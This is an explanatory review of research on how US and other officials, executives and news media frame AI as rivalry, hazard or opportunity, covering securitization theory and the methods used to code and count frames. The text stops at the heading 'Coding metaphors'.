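# How legislators, executives and journalists frame AI: content analysis and its power to predict policy

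## What a frame is and where AI frames are found

Politicians, company executives and journalists often describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest their country must win, a danger that needs controls, or a source of wealth. Researchers in political science and communication studies call such ways of presenting an issue frames. Over roughly the past decade, they have counted and interpreted AI frames in legislative hearings, speeches, social media posts, company statements and news, most of it American. They want both to describe these frames and to predict policy, since a change in how officials talk about AI might be an early sign of a change in what governments do about it.

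In 2020 the Future of Defense Task Force, a group of members of the US House of Representatives, described losing the AI contest to China as a "significant economic and national security threat to the United States". *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) uses this statement to illustrate one common frame. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place for fear of "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study of news coverage for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes his remark as an example of another frame.

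For the task force, the problem is falling behind, a foreign government is to blame, and the natural remedy is to spend more and move faster. For Selva, the problem is a weapon that escapes command, the blame falls on whoever fields it without rules, possibly his own side, and the remedy is restraint. Both statements could be true, and the same general could make both.

### Entman's four functions

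Most of this research uses the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing. According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), to frame an issue is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news, in which journalists identified certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and commended US support for the other side. A sentence may perform several of these four functions, though many perform none, and a frame in a given text need not include them all.

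What a speaker leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war probably later. Coverage rarely mentioned negotiation, because no prominent politician argued for it.

Entman also drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one program was described as certain to save 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same program was described as leaving 400 people to die, 22 percent chose it. This is an equivalence frame, in which only the wording changes. AI frames are nearly all emphasis frames, which draw attention to different facts, as the task force and Selva did. The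 size of Kahneman and Tversky's effect is therefore a poor guide to how talk of a race with China affects an audience. Entman cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence readers, who bring frames of their own.

Framing differs from agenda-setting, which is influence over how much attention an issue gets. Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, measured both in Twitter posts by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. Of about 1.1 million posts, 1,477 were about AI, which indicates how much attention members gave it. Framing is measured by how those 1,477 posts divide among frames, and the proportions could stay the same even if members posted about AI ten times as often.

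A frame also differs from sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. Entman complained of coders who simply add up favorable and unfavorable messages. Alarmed speeches about Chinese AI and about AI-enabled fraud would score alike on tone, yet they call for quite different laws. Researchers also confuse frames with topics. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, points to studies of AI and big data in which researchers promise frames but list topics. Within the topic "AI and jobs", the claim that AI will replace workers and leave them poorer is a frame because it identifies a problem.

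### Diagnosis and response

Sociologists who study protest movements classify framing by its function. In *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, Benford and Snow (2000) distinguish three types: diagnostic framing, in which activists say what the problem is and who is to blame; prognostic framing, in which they say what to do about it; and motivational framing, in which they call people to act, often by stressing urgency. Talk of a race conveys urgency almost by definition. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) call proposed remedies response frames and widen diagnosis to include opportunities as well as threats.

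The distinction earns its keep because people who agree on a danger can want very different things done about it. Suppose two legislators both expect AI to destroy jobs. Chueri and Törnberg list four responses open to them:

- compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income;
- training;
- enablement and investment, meaning support for firms, infrastructure and a public AI strategy;
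- regulation and restriction, which runs from safeguards at work to moratoria and taxes on robots.

In October 2025 US Senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. Another senator could have cited the same number to support retraining grants.

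Benford and Snow cite research in which a movement's diagnosis, meaning the problems and causes it names, tends to limit the solutions its members regard as reasonable. They also found that allies disagree over blame. Nuclear disarmament groups in the 1980s agreed on the threat but quarreled bitterly over whether to attribute it to runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. A count of warnings about AI is therefore weak evidence for predicting policy unless it also records whom the speakers blame and what they ask for.

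### Three AI frames and their many names

Most published categories fit roughly under three headings. The rivalry frame presents AI as a contest that a country must not lose to an adversary, usually China. Its strongest form, which international relations scholars study as securitization, presents the adversary's progress as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The safety frame presents AI itself as a source of harm, from present problems such as bias and fraud to the loss of human control. Schiff expects people who use this frame to favor stricter regulation and precaution. The opportunity frame presents AI as a source of growth, productivity or scientific and social benefit. According to Schiff, its advocates typically want research funding, a larger trained workforce and closer coordination among industry, government and universities.

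| Frame | Schiff | Imbrie and colleagues | Chueri and Törnberg (AI and work only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Competition | AI Competition | No separate category |
| Safety | Ethics | Killer Robots; World Without Work | Threat |
| Opportunity | Innovation | Economic Gold Rush | Opportunity |

The rows are only rough equivalents. Imbrie and colleagues count any race between two or more actors as competition, including one between companies, so their figure for AI Competition covers more than rivalry with China. Chueri and Törnberg put competitiveness under opportunity, so some speeches that touch on rivalry count as opportunity. Killer Robots is mainly about autonomous weapons, and World Without Work includes the optimistic argument that machines will make up for falling birth rates in Japan. The safety row is the loosest match. Schiff's ethics category covers safety along with privacy,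 discrimination, transparency and unemployment, and Schiff notes that a distinct "AI safety" frame, which adds existential risk, gained ground in the 2020s. Two researchers could therefore both report more talk of safety when one has measured talk of discrimination and the other talk of human extinction.

Speakers also combine frames, sometimes in a single sentence. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines presented trustworthy AI as the key to "responsible competitiveness", which combines safety with economic advantage. A 2020 US executive order tied AI adoption to public trust, making the protection of privacy and civil rights a condition of gaining the benefits. A coder who had to choose one frame for either sentence would miss the other frame. Schiff allowed several frames per text and found that the great majority of posts contained only one, while *New York Times* articles,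 being longer, often contained more.

### Who shapes each kind of record

The person whose name is on a statement did not always choose its frame, and this varies with the kind of record.

Written testimony gives a hearing witness the most control over wording. The Senate generally requires it at least a day in advance, so witnesses can draft it with care, though the committee sets the subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, oral testimony in the House generally summarizes the written text. A researcher who counts both may count the same frame twice.

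Members and witnesses both shape the exchanges that follow. House rules give each committee member five minutes to question each witness, and the member picks the subject. A witness asked whether China is ahead will talk about China, whatever the written statement emphasized. Staff also influence the exchanges, since they commonly prepare opening statements and suggested questions.

In floor speeches, where members address the chamber without witnesses, Chueri and Törnberg found that government parties tend to frame AI as an opportunity, while opposition parties tend to frame it as a threat. The difference remained after controlling for party family, country and year. An election could therefore change how a party talks about AI even if its members' views stay the same.

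Legislators post on social media under their own names and without following committee procedure, but these posts over-represent enthusiasts. Of the 612 members in Schiff's data who posted anything, 291 posted about AI, and only 42 did so ten times or more.

Companies speak for themselves most directly in submissions, such as responses to an agency's request for public comment. The company chooses every word, but the agency writes the questions, and the company usually has a stake in the answer.

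News mixes all of these voices with the journalist's. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", since politicians compete with one another and with reporters to put it there. Companies can publish their frames more directly, through press releases, and a good deal of what Imbrie and colleagues count as media framing is promotional copy of this kind. The source with the most framed articles in their study was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30 percent of the AI Competition items and about 45 percent of the Economic Gold Rush items, compared with 8 percent for Killer Robots.

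### How a committee stages a hearing

Researchers study congressional hearings because they are public, regular and recorded verbatim. Hearings are also planned. The Congressional Research Service's checklist for staff, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), begins with a memorandum to the chair on the hearing's scope, expected outcome, possible witnesses and political considerations. Its House equivalent, *House Committee Hearings* (2015), includes the hearing's "message" among those considerations. The chair then approves the plan. Under the House Oversight Committee's *119th Committee Rules* (2025), the chair announces the subject, and members receive a memorandum explaining the hearing's purpose and why each witness is appearing. The majority party therefore often makes the first framing decision when it chooses the hearing's title.

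Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only people with a particular point of view, according to the guide to arranging witnesses titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). They also decide the order of speakers and may include a celebrity to attract coverage. In both chambers, a majority of the minority party's members on most committees can demand at least one day of hearings with witnesses of their choice. They rarely do, because the two sides usually negotiate a list beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) explains that even when the minority makes this demand, a House committee need not permit testimony that strays from the announced subject. A minority that wanted to talk about algorithmic bias at a hearing on competition with China would have to show that bias was relevant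 to that subject.

One small example is the June 2026 hearing of the Committee on House Administration, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis*. The title already presents AI as an enabler. The only witness was the head of the research service, and the committee's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* opened with the service "leveraging AI while maintaining high standards". Someone coding the transcript would find the opportunity frame, but that result would mostly reflect whom the committee invited.

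The stage of legislation also affects which witnesses committees call. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, uses data on 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018. When there was no bill, committees relied more on witnesses who offer analysis, such as officials and think-tank researchers. Once there was a bill, they had more reason to show that affected groups supported it. As Congress moves from exploratory hearings on AI to bills, the mix of witnesses will probably change, and the mix of frames will probably change as a result.

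### Words, views and policy

Studies of AI framing conflate the question of whether the words changed with other questions that need different evidence. Counts can show whether the words changed if the records stay comparable. If control of a committee passes to the other party and the new chair schedules hearings on China, the share of talk about rivalry may jump even though no member's beliefs have changed.

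It is harder to establish whether the speakers' views changed. CSET's *Mainframes*, the forerunner of the study by Imbrie and colleagues, treats rhetoric as a barometer of public and elite opinion, but also notes that opinion makers use language to influence others and to justify new investments. The more strategic the language is, the less reliably it indicates what people think. An executive who has noticed that senators respond to warnings about China may issue more of them without being any more worried. Comparing what the same person tells different audiences over several years helps a little.

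Showing that a frame influenced policy requires a dated decision and some reason to think that it would not have happened anyway. Ban and colleagues report that at the end of a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said he could tie proposals in his legislative framework to "specific comments made by Sam Altman or others who have testified". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI. Blumenthal's remark is an unusually direct statement that a witness's words reached a draft. But committees also pick witnesses who will support what they already mean to propose, so the influence may have run the other way, and a framework still has to go through several steps to become law.

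## When threat talk becomes a security claim: securitization theory

A politician can call China a rival or AI a hazard and still leave the response to ordinary politics. Some speakers go further and say that survival is at stake and the usual procedures are too slow or too weak. Securitization theory tries to explain how such claims succeed or fail, and what governments can do once people accept them. It appeals to people trying to predict AI policy because it links a recognizable kind of speech to a recognizable kind of decision.

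### The Copenhagen School

Ole Wæver set out the idea in 1989 at a peace research institute in Copenhagen. According to Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, he drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them, as when someone gets married by saying "I do." Wæver argued that a leader who calls something a security problem is also acting, by claiming a special right to use whatever means are needed to stop it.

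In 1998 Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde published the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. It has five parts:

- a securitizing actor, who makes the claim, and who may be a political leader, an agency, a lobbyist or a pressure group;
- a referent object, which is the thing the actor says is in danger, such as a nation or humanity;
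- an existential threat, meaning a danger to that object's survival;
- exceptional measures, which go outside the normal bounds of political procedure;
- an audience, whose acceptance the actor needs.

The theory leaves open whether the danger is real. A researcher can conclude that politicians have securitized AI and still believe their fear was justified.

Baele and Thomson use the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared France "at war" with the virus and defended measures unprecedented in peacetime as necessary to protect citizens and the nation's cohesion. His speech was a securitizing move, an attempt to have the virus treated as a threat of this kind. It succeeded as a securitization only insofar as the French accepted both the description and the restrictions. Such moves can fail, and some leaders never make them. Sweden's government, for example,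 avoided war language and appealed to individual responsibility.

Acceptance can also be partial. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over the public but got the vote he needed in Parliament. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, use the case to distinguish moral support from a formal mandate.

The speaker's standing and the circumstances affect a security claim's chance of success. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), an article on AI and geopolitics, adds that abstract threats meet little resistance when the audience has no direct experience to contradict them. If so, voters should accept a warning about Chinese military AI more readily than one about software they use at work every day.

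The Copenhagen authors generally disapproved of securitization because it narrows debate and lets officials escape the normal rules. They preferred to return issues to ordinary bargaining. Other scholars reply that a real emergency may justify securitization.

### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

The 1998 model fits war rhetoric well but does not fit most regulation. Climate policy showed this mismatch, as officials warned of grave danger and then responded with planning and treaties. The political scientist Olaf Corry and others therefore separated claims about threats from claims about risks. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies a later version of this scheme to AI.

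| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct danger to survival, often from an adversary | Conditions that could lead to harm | An issue that government can manage and adjust |
| What the speaker wants | Defense against the danger | Better governance and more resilience | The best balance with other goals |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precaution and safety margins | Trade-offs |

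President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this compatible with ordinary politics, since drug and aircraft makers face similar duties. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a given capability would probably require securitization first. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave an example of policy based on threat in 2024, when it recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) faster.

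Each logic has drawbacks. Threat talk can keep a country in a permanent state of crisis and divert money from other needs. Risk talk can make insecurity seem normal and encourage constant surveillance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk logic because they think it leaves more room for cooperation and can eventually give way to ordinary politics. The word "security" alone is a poor predictor of policy, since it may precede either a secret program or a reporting requirement.

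### When humanity is the referent object

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver gave the name macrosecuritization to security claims made on a scale larger than the state. Such a claim can organize many smaller ones, as the Cold War did. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* examines how China has positioned itself in debates where speakers claim to defend humanity, civilization or nature, including those over nuclear weapons and climate.

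Security claims made on behalf of humanity have mostly failed to get states to act. Nathan Sears studied why states fail to act on existential threats to humanity and concluded that the main reason was rivalry between great powers. When national security dominates, each government puts its own power ahead of dealing with the common danger. Buzan and Wæver suggested that nations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does because nations have a clear opponent to define themselves against. Humanity has no such opponent, and no world government can act for it.

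This conflict arises in AI. Officials who believe that a Chinese lead would be fatal see slowing down as surrender, even if it would reduce the danger of losing control of AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe an extreme case in which a state bombs a rival's data centers to stop the rival from gaining an insurmountable advantage.

But measures taken for national security can also protect everyone. If the US government made companies guard their model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) so that China could not copy them, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than which threat a government fears and how it protects itself.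 This weakens any simple forecast that more talk of national security means less cooperation.

### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these distinctions on 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They chose authoritative speakers, and they selected government reports that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They marked passages with 30 codes, some based on the theory and others added after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together.

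Security was the most frequent term, with 1,367 appearances, followed by risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575), regulation (457), protection (388), threat (383), impact (293) and adversary (255). Regulation appeared with risk 66 times and with threat only 7 times, which fits the idea of a separate risk logic. Militarization appeared with adversary 18 times, while regulation did so once. But militarization also appeared with risk more often than with threat (27 times versus 11), so the terms do not fall neatly into separate risk and threat vocabularies.

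Two government documents differ most clearly. In Biden's executive order, risk made up 42 percent of all codings and regulation 20 percent, while militarization made up less than 2 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as mainly risk-based, with national security as one of the things it was meant to protect. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, militarization made up nearly 11 percent of codings and regulation about 3 percent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the report and classed it as threat-based. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 statement by Secretary of State Antony Blinken, fitted ordinary politics better than either security logic.

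Technical bodies mostly warned of dangers to humanity as a whole. In statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, scientists warned of catastrophic risks and proposed international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify these statements as risk-based macrosecuritization, and a one-sentence warning of extinction from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, as threat-based macrosecuritization. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner is an exception among the experts. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he describes the "free world" as in danger and China as the chief rival.

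The study is good evidence that both logics exist in American debate. It cannot show how common either is, because the researchers picked the texts for their relevance (a purposive sample). They searched for government documents about AI and security, so they were likely to find that security was a leading code. The totals also do not weight speakers equally, because a long report contributes far more codings than a single sentence.

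A sample of 25 texts also cannot show why speakers differ. The executive order and the commission's report came from different institutions, under different presidents, four years apart. They are also different kinds of document. An executive order instructs agencies, so it is unsurprising that it mentions regulation often. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether the Trump administration favored the language of threat and the Biden administration the language of risk, but call the evidence inconclusive, partly because a 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in government leaned toward risk. Their description of the method does not mention checking whether a second coder would assign the same codes. Because they studied speakers and not listeners, they could identify securitizing moves but could not tell which ones succeeded.

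### China and Europe

Critics have questioned whether a theory that depends on a persuaded audience applies outside liberal democracies. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that it does. On this account, China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. This message is more persuasive because of old anxieties about China's technology, the Communist Party's concern for the security of its rule and tension with other great powers.

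In the Copenhagen School's account, leaders make security claims to win public permission to depart from normal procedure. Chinese leaders seldom need that permission, but they do need investment and effort from people they cannot direct in every detail. Acceptance would therefore show more in what companies and local officials do than in votes. Zeng also thinks the government could harm the industry it wants to make a world leader by encouraging an inward-looking technological nationalism.

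In a later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), Zeng describes how the American chatbot made Chinese officials fear both falling behind and losing ideological control. They regulated generative AI while trying to advance it. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed Americans. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. This pattern complicates any study of a single country, since events in China may cause a new American security claim.

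A different explanation gives speeches a smaller role. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved in cycles between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the country's technological capabilities and economic position. If those judgments are the main cause, they may produce both the security talk and the policy, and the talk may have no separate effect on policy.

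Comparisons with Europe suggest that the same security words can lead to different kinds of regulation. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analyzed official texts from the European Union, the United States and China issued between 2023 and 2025. They measured how strongly other words were associated with "safety" in windows of 15 words, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the words occur only together. The strongest association was with "health" in EU texts (0.52), "robustness" in American texts (0.38) and "stability" in Chinese texts (0.24), where one word means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable and China as infrastructure to keep socially stable.

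The European result rests on more evidence than the American one. "Health" falls within 975 windows in the EU texts, while "robustness" falls within only 15 in the American texts, the number that a single use of the word would produce with 15-word windows. Guo and Zhang also caution that policy texts show how governments intend to govern, which may differ from how they enforce the rules.

### Two passages against the checklist

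At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "hostile foreign adversaries" were weaponizing AI and that authoritarian regimes were using it to strengthen their armed forces, intelligence and surveillance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the speech as an example of rivalry framing. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is a common example of fear of AI itself, including fear of losing control of it. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

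| Part of the theory | Vance, 2025 | Center for AI Safety, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | The US vice president | The center and the signatories |
| Referent object | Implied: the United States and its partners | Humanity |
| Existential threat | Adversaries armed with AI, though he does not mention survival here | Extinction |
| Exceptional measures | None in this passage | None; only "a global priority" |
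| Audience | Governments and companies at the summit | Unspecified, but presumably governments and the public |

Neither passage meets every item on the checklist. The extinction statement makes the stronger claim about survival, but its signatories had no authority to order action. Vance held high office but described a danger short of national extinction.

The extinction statement is also hard to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat it as threat-based because nuclear war has historically justified exceptional measures. But the signatories wrote about mitigating a risk, and a coder who gave those words more weight could reasonably choose the risk logic.

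Vance's passage raises a different difficulty. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how politicians who equate AI leadership with national security can argue against regulation by turning a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of survival. The result would be fewer rules for companies, whereas the Copenhagen School mostly had in mind governments that take on extra powers. Ordinary politics also often produces deregulation without any security claim. A researcher using the theory for prediction must therefore decide in advance whether declining to regulate counts as an exceptional measure. The proposal for a Manhattan Project is a much easier case because it involves both a rival and an extraordinary program.

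### Objections and replies

A security claim's success depends on its audience, but Balzacq and his coauthors found that the audience is one of the least developed parts of the original theory. In the 1998 book, a claim must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but the book gives no way to measure resonance. Scholars also disagree about whether the audience must accept the description of the threat, the proposed response or both.

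Some researchers treat a policy change as the sign that an audience has accepted a claim. This may be adequate for historical work, but it makes prediction circular, because the policy is both the evidence of acceptance and the result that acceptance is supposed to explain. A better approach is to identify the enabling audience, the people whose consent the speaker needs in order to act. *The Audience in Securitization Theory* also urges researchers to establish which audiences a speaker must persuade. For a large new federal program, the enabling audience is Congress, whose votes are recorded. For a step the president can order alone, it may be a handful of officials who leave no public record.

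Another objection is that officials can turn an issue into a security matter through routine work, without dramatic speeches. Didier Bigo, a leading figure in the Paris School, pointed to population profiling and risk assessment in European migration control. In AI, a security agency might gradually take over model testing without any leader declaring an emergency, and a researcher who counted only speeches would miss the change.

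Balzacq and his coauthors reply that researchers should study speech and practice together, looking at databases, budgets and administrative rules as well as hearings. But if the theory covers every routine precaution, it becomes hard to tell what isn't securitization. Migration scholars already disagree about the EU border agency Frontex. Some regard it as a product of securitization, while Andrew Neal attributes its creation to a risk approach.

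The most serious objection to using the theory here is that scholars built it to interpret politics, not to forecast it. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes a long-standing division between "philosophical" and "sociological" readings. Broadly, in the philosophical reading a security claim gets its power from the act of speaking, while in the sociological reading its power depends on who is speaking, to whom and in what circumstances. Only the sociological reading offers much to test. Stritzel (2007) had already found internal tensions in the Copenhagen School's attempt to combine speech act, actor and audience with a set of favorable conditions. Some scholars regard securitization as simply one kind of framing.

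The existing research makes forecasting even harder. Balzacq and his coauthors note that scholars have concentrated on successful cases, which makes it hard to learn what distinguishes success from failure. According to Baele and Thomson, empirical studies rarely explain how researchers selected speeches, and only a few use quantitative methods.

Baele and Thomson see nothing in the theory that rules out such methods. Georgios Karyotis and Stratos Patrikios, for example, used survey data to study hostility to immigrants in Greece. When politicians softened their language, attitudes changed little among religious Greeks who were more exposed to the Orthodox Church's anti-immigrant message. A prediction based only on politicians' speeches would have been wrong. Other researchers use process tracing to find out why some moves succeed, reconstructing the steps from a claim to a decision.

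### Predictions that could fail

A fair test on AI would measure acceptance before the policy decision, through votes, polls or recorded statements, and would include claims that audiences rejected. The theory would then predict that:

- exceptional measures follow accepted claims about survival more often than rejected ones;
- threat language precedes secrecy and emergency powers, while risk language precedes testing, reporting and safety margins, even when different people code the speeches and the measures;
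- claims about a national adversary make agreements between the United States and China less likely, except where both governments fear the same danger, such as biological weapons designed with AI;
- security claims help to predict measures even after researchers account for how leaders judge their country's technological and economic position.

The Copenhagen version would be hard to defend if governments regularly adopted exceptional AI measures that no prominent speaker had defended as necessary for survival. Such a pattern would not surprise scholars who study routine practice.

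## How texts are turned into frame counts, and how the counts go wrong

To test predictions like these, researchers need to know how often speakers present AI as a contest, a hazard or an opportunity, and whether that is changing. Suppose a study reports that the rivalry frame rose from 18 to 30 percent of what people said at congressional hearings on AI. Those figures depend on which hearings the researchers included, what they counted as one use of the frame, how often their coders were wrong and who spoke.

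### Choosing what to count

Researchers usually collect texts by keyword search, and their choice of keywords affects which frames they find. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out "AI" and "KI" because the abbreviations also matched things like authors' initials, and they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant articles as a result. For *Thirteen Ways of Looking at an Algorithm*, Kessler, Ponniah and colleagues (2025) combined AI terms with words such as "copyright", "labor" and "privacy" because they were interested in the creative industries. The resulting collection suits that purpose but probably contains little about military rivalry, and careful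 coding can't make up for that.

Researchers also choose a unit, the piece of text that gets a label, such as a whole article, a paragraph or a turn (one uninterrupted stretch of speech at a hearing). Longer units are more likely to contain a frame. In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) describe software they built for CSET to find the AI competition frame in news. Human coders had found the frame in 942 of 14,072 articles that mentioned AI, or 6.7 percent. Within those 942 articles, only about 7 percent of paragraphs contained it. If the other articles were about as long, the frame appeared in roughly half a percent of all paragraphs, so a headline could correctly report either 6.7 percent of articles or half a percent of paragraphs.

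A frame's prevalence depends just as much on the denominator, the number of articles researchers divide by. Zai and her coauthors found 2,594 articles, then dropped those that mentioned AI without interpreting it, such as event listings, which left 1,588. A frame that appeared in 400 articles would have a prevalence of 25 percent if they divided by the articles they kept, or 15 percent if they divided by all the articles they found.

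### Codebooks and double coding

A codebook needs examples of what doesn't count as well as what does. Ghosh and Loustaunau counted a passage only if it described competition between two or more actors in a discussion of AI. A sentence about a Chinese company that often beats American firms in speech-processing contests qualified. The phrase "trade war" didn't qualify if the war wasn't about AI, and a company "under fire" didn't qualify because that describes only one actor.

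Even with rules this clear, coders can mark irrelevant passages. One passage they marked contains the word "competition" but describes robots at a contest that failed to get out of their vehicles. Two coders could agree on its label, and it would still be useless as evidence of rivalry between states. Methodologists therefore distinguish reliability, which is whether coders agree, from validity, which is whether their labels capture the intended concept.

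To measure reliability, two or more people code the same sample independently. The simplest measure is the percentage of texts on which they agree, but it flatters coders when a frame is rare. If one coder finds the rivalry frame in 4 percent of passages and another never finds it at all, they agree 96 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

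Here Pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each coder uses the label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 1,000 passages. Each marks 40 as rivalry, but they agree on only 20 of these. They also agree that 940 passages lack the frame, so Pₒ is 0.96. By chance they would both say yes 0.16 percent of the time (0.04 × 0.04) and both say no 92.16 percent of the time (0.96 × 0.96), so Pₑ is about 0.92. Kappa is 0.48, which better reflects that each coder rejected half of the passages the other marked as rivalry.

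Other coefficients define chance differently. Zai and her coauthors used a version by Brennan and Prediger, which assumes that guessing coders would choose every category equally often. With only two categories, that makes Pₑ 0.5, and the same two coders would score 0.92. A reader who sees "kappa" in a methods section needs to know which one it is. (Zai's team had more than two categories. Its eleven coders scored 0.70 for frames after three rounds of test coding.)

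Ghosh and Loustaunau report agreement as plain percentages: 97 percent for articles and 87 percent for paragraphs. Since the frame appeared in about 7 percent of the paragraphs, coders who marked paragraphs at random at that rate would also agree about 87 percent of the time. Their coders were almost certainly not guessing, because software later learned to predict the paragraph labels well. The 87 percent may measure something stricter than simple agreement, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

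Low agreement often comes from vague instructions. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two coders. For climate security, a concept from securitization research, the three authors agreed on 87 percent of pairwise comparisons, yet alpha was only 0.43 because the label was rare. For a concept about an adversary's domestic politics, alpha was about 0.27. They then wrote clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. When they recoded the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64.

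These coders had no training and never discussed difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably do better. Still, the improvement suggests that working on the codebook may be more useful than spending the same time on more coding.

### Five ways to code the rest

With a workable codebook, researchers can continue by hand or turn to software. The methods differ in the kinds of language they handle well.

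| Method | How it finds a frame | What it detects well | What it misses or mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand coding | People apply the codebook | Context, implied claims, who is speaking | Anything outside a small sample; coders tire and drift |
| Dictionary method | Software searches for listed words | Stock phrases such as "arms race" | Paraphrases, denials and new vocabulary |
| Topic model | Software groups words that occur together, and people name the groups | Subjects the researchers did not expect | Who holds a view, and often whether they are for or against |
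| Trained classifier | Software learns from texts that people have labeled | Wording similar to the examples | Rare frames and unfamiliar wording |
| LLM coding | A large language model follows a codebook in its prompt | Paraphrases and context | Cases that vary with the model and prompt |

A dictionary takes little effort to apply, which made it practical for Imbrie and colleagues to search more than seven million articles. It is also transparent, and anyone who runs it again on the same texts gets the same result. But a simple word list would count a senator who says "this is not an arms race" as using the rivalry frame, and would miss one who says that Beijing must never get there before us.

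Topic models need no word list because they find clusters of words in the texts. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) used one on news and Twitter posts about AI and reported many "atomic frames", which the researchers then sorted by hand into four broad categories. News had relatively more about components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, while Twitter had more about social issues, such as European law. However, labels like "European law" name topics rather than frames.

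LLM coding could come closer to human reading. Kessler and colleagues planned to test this with DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, on 3,770 articles about generative AI from the year after ChatGPT's release. They developed five frames from reading the articles (intellectual property, labor, information use, surveillance and climate), each with a positive and a negative version. The model and four human coders would then apply the same scheme, and the researchers would compare the results. In October 2025 they were still coding and had no reliability figures. Their scheme has no frame for national rivalry, so neither the model nor the human coders could record that frame, however often it occurred.

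Automated coding may not be worthwhile for a small project. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that hand coding can still be cheaper once researchers count the time they spend on training and on refining prompts.

### Coding metaphors

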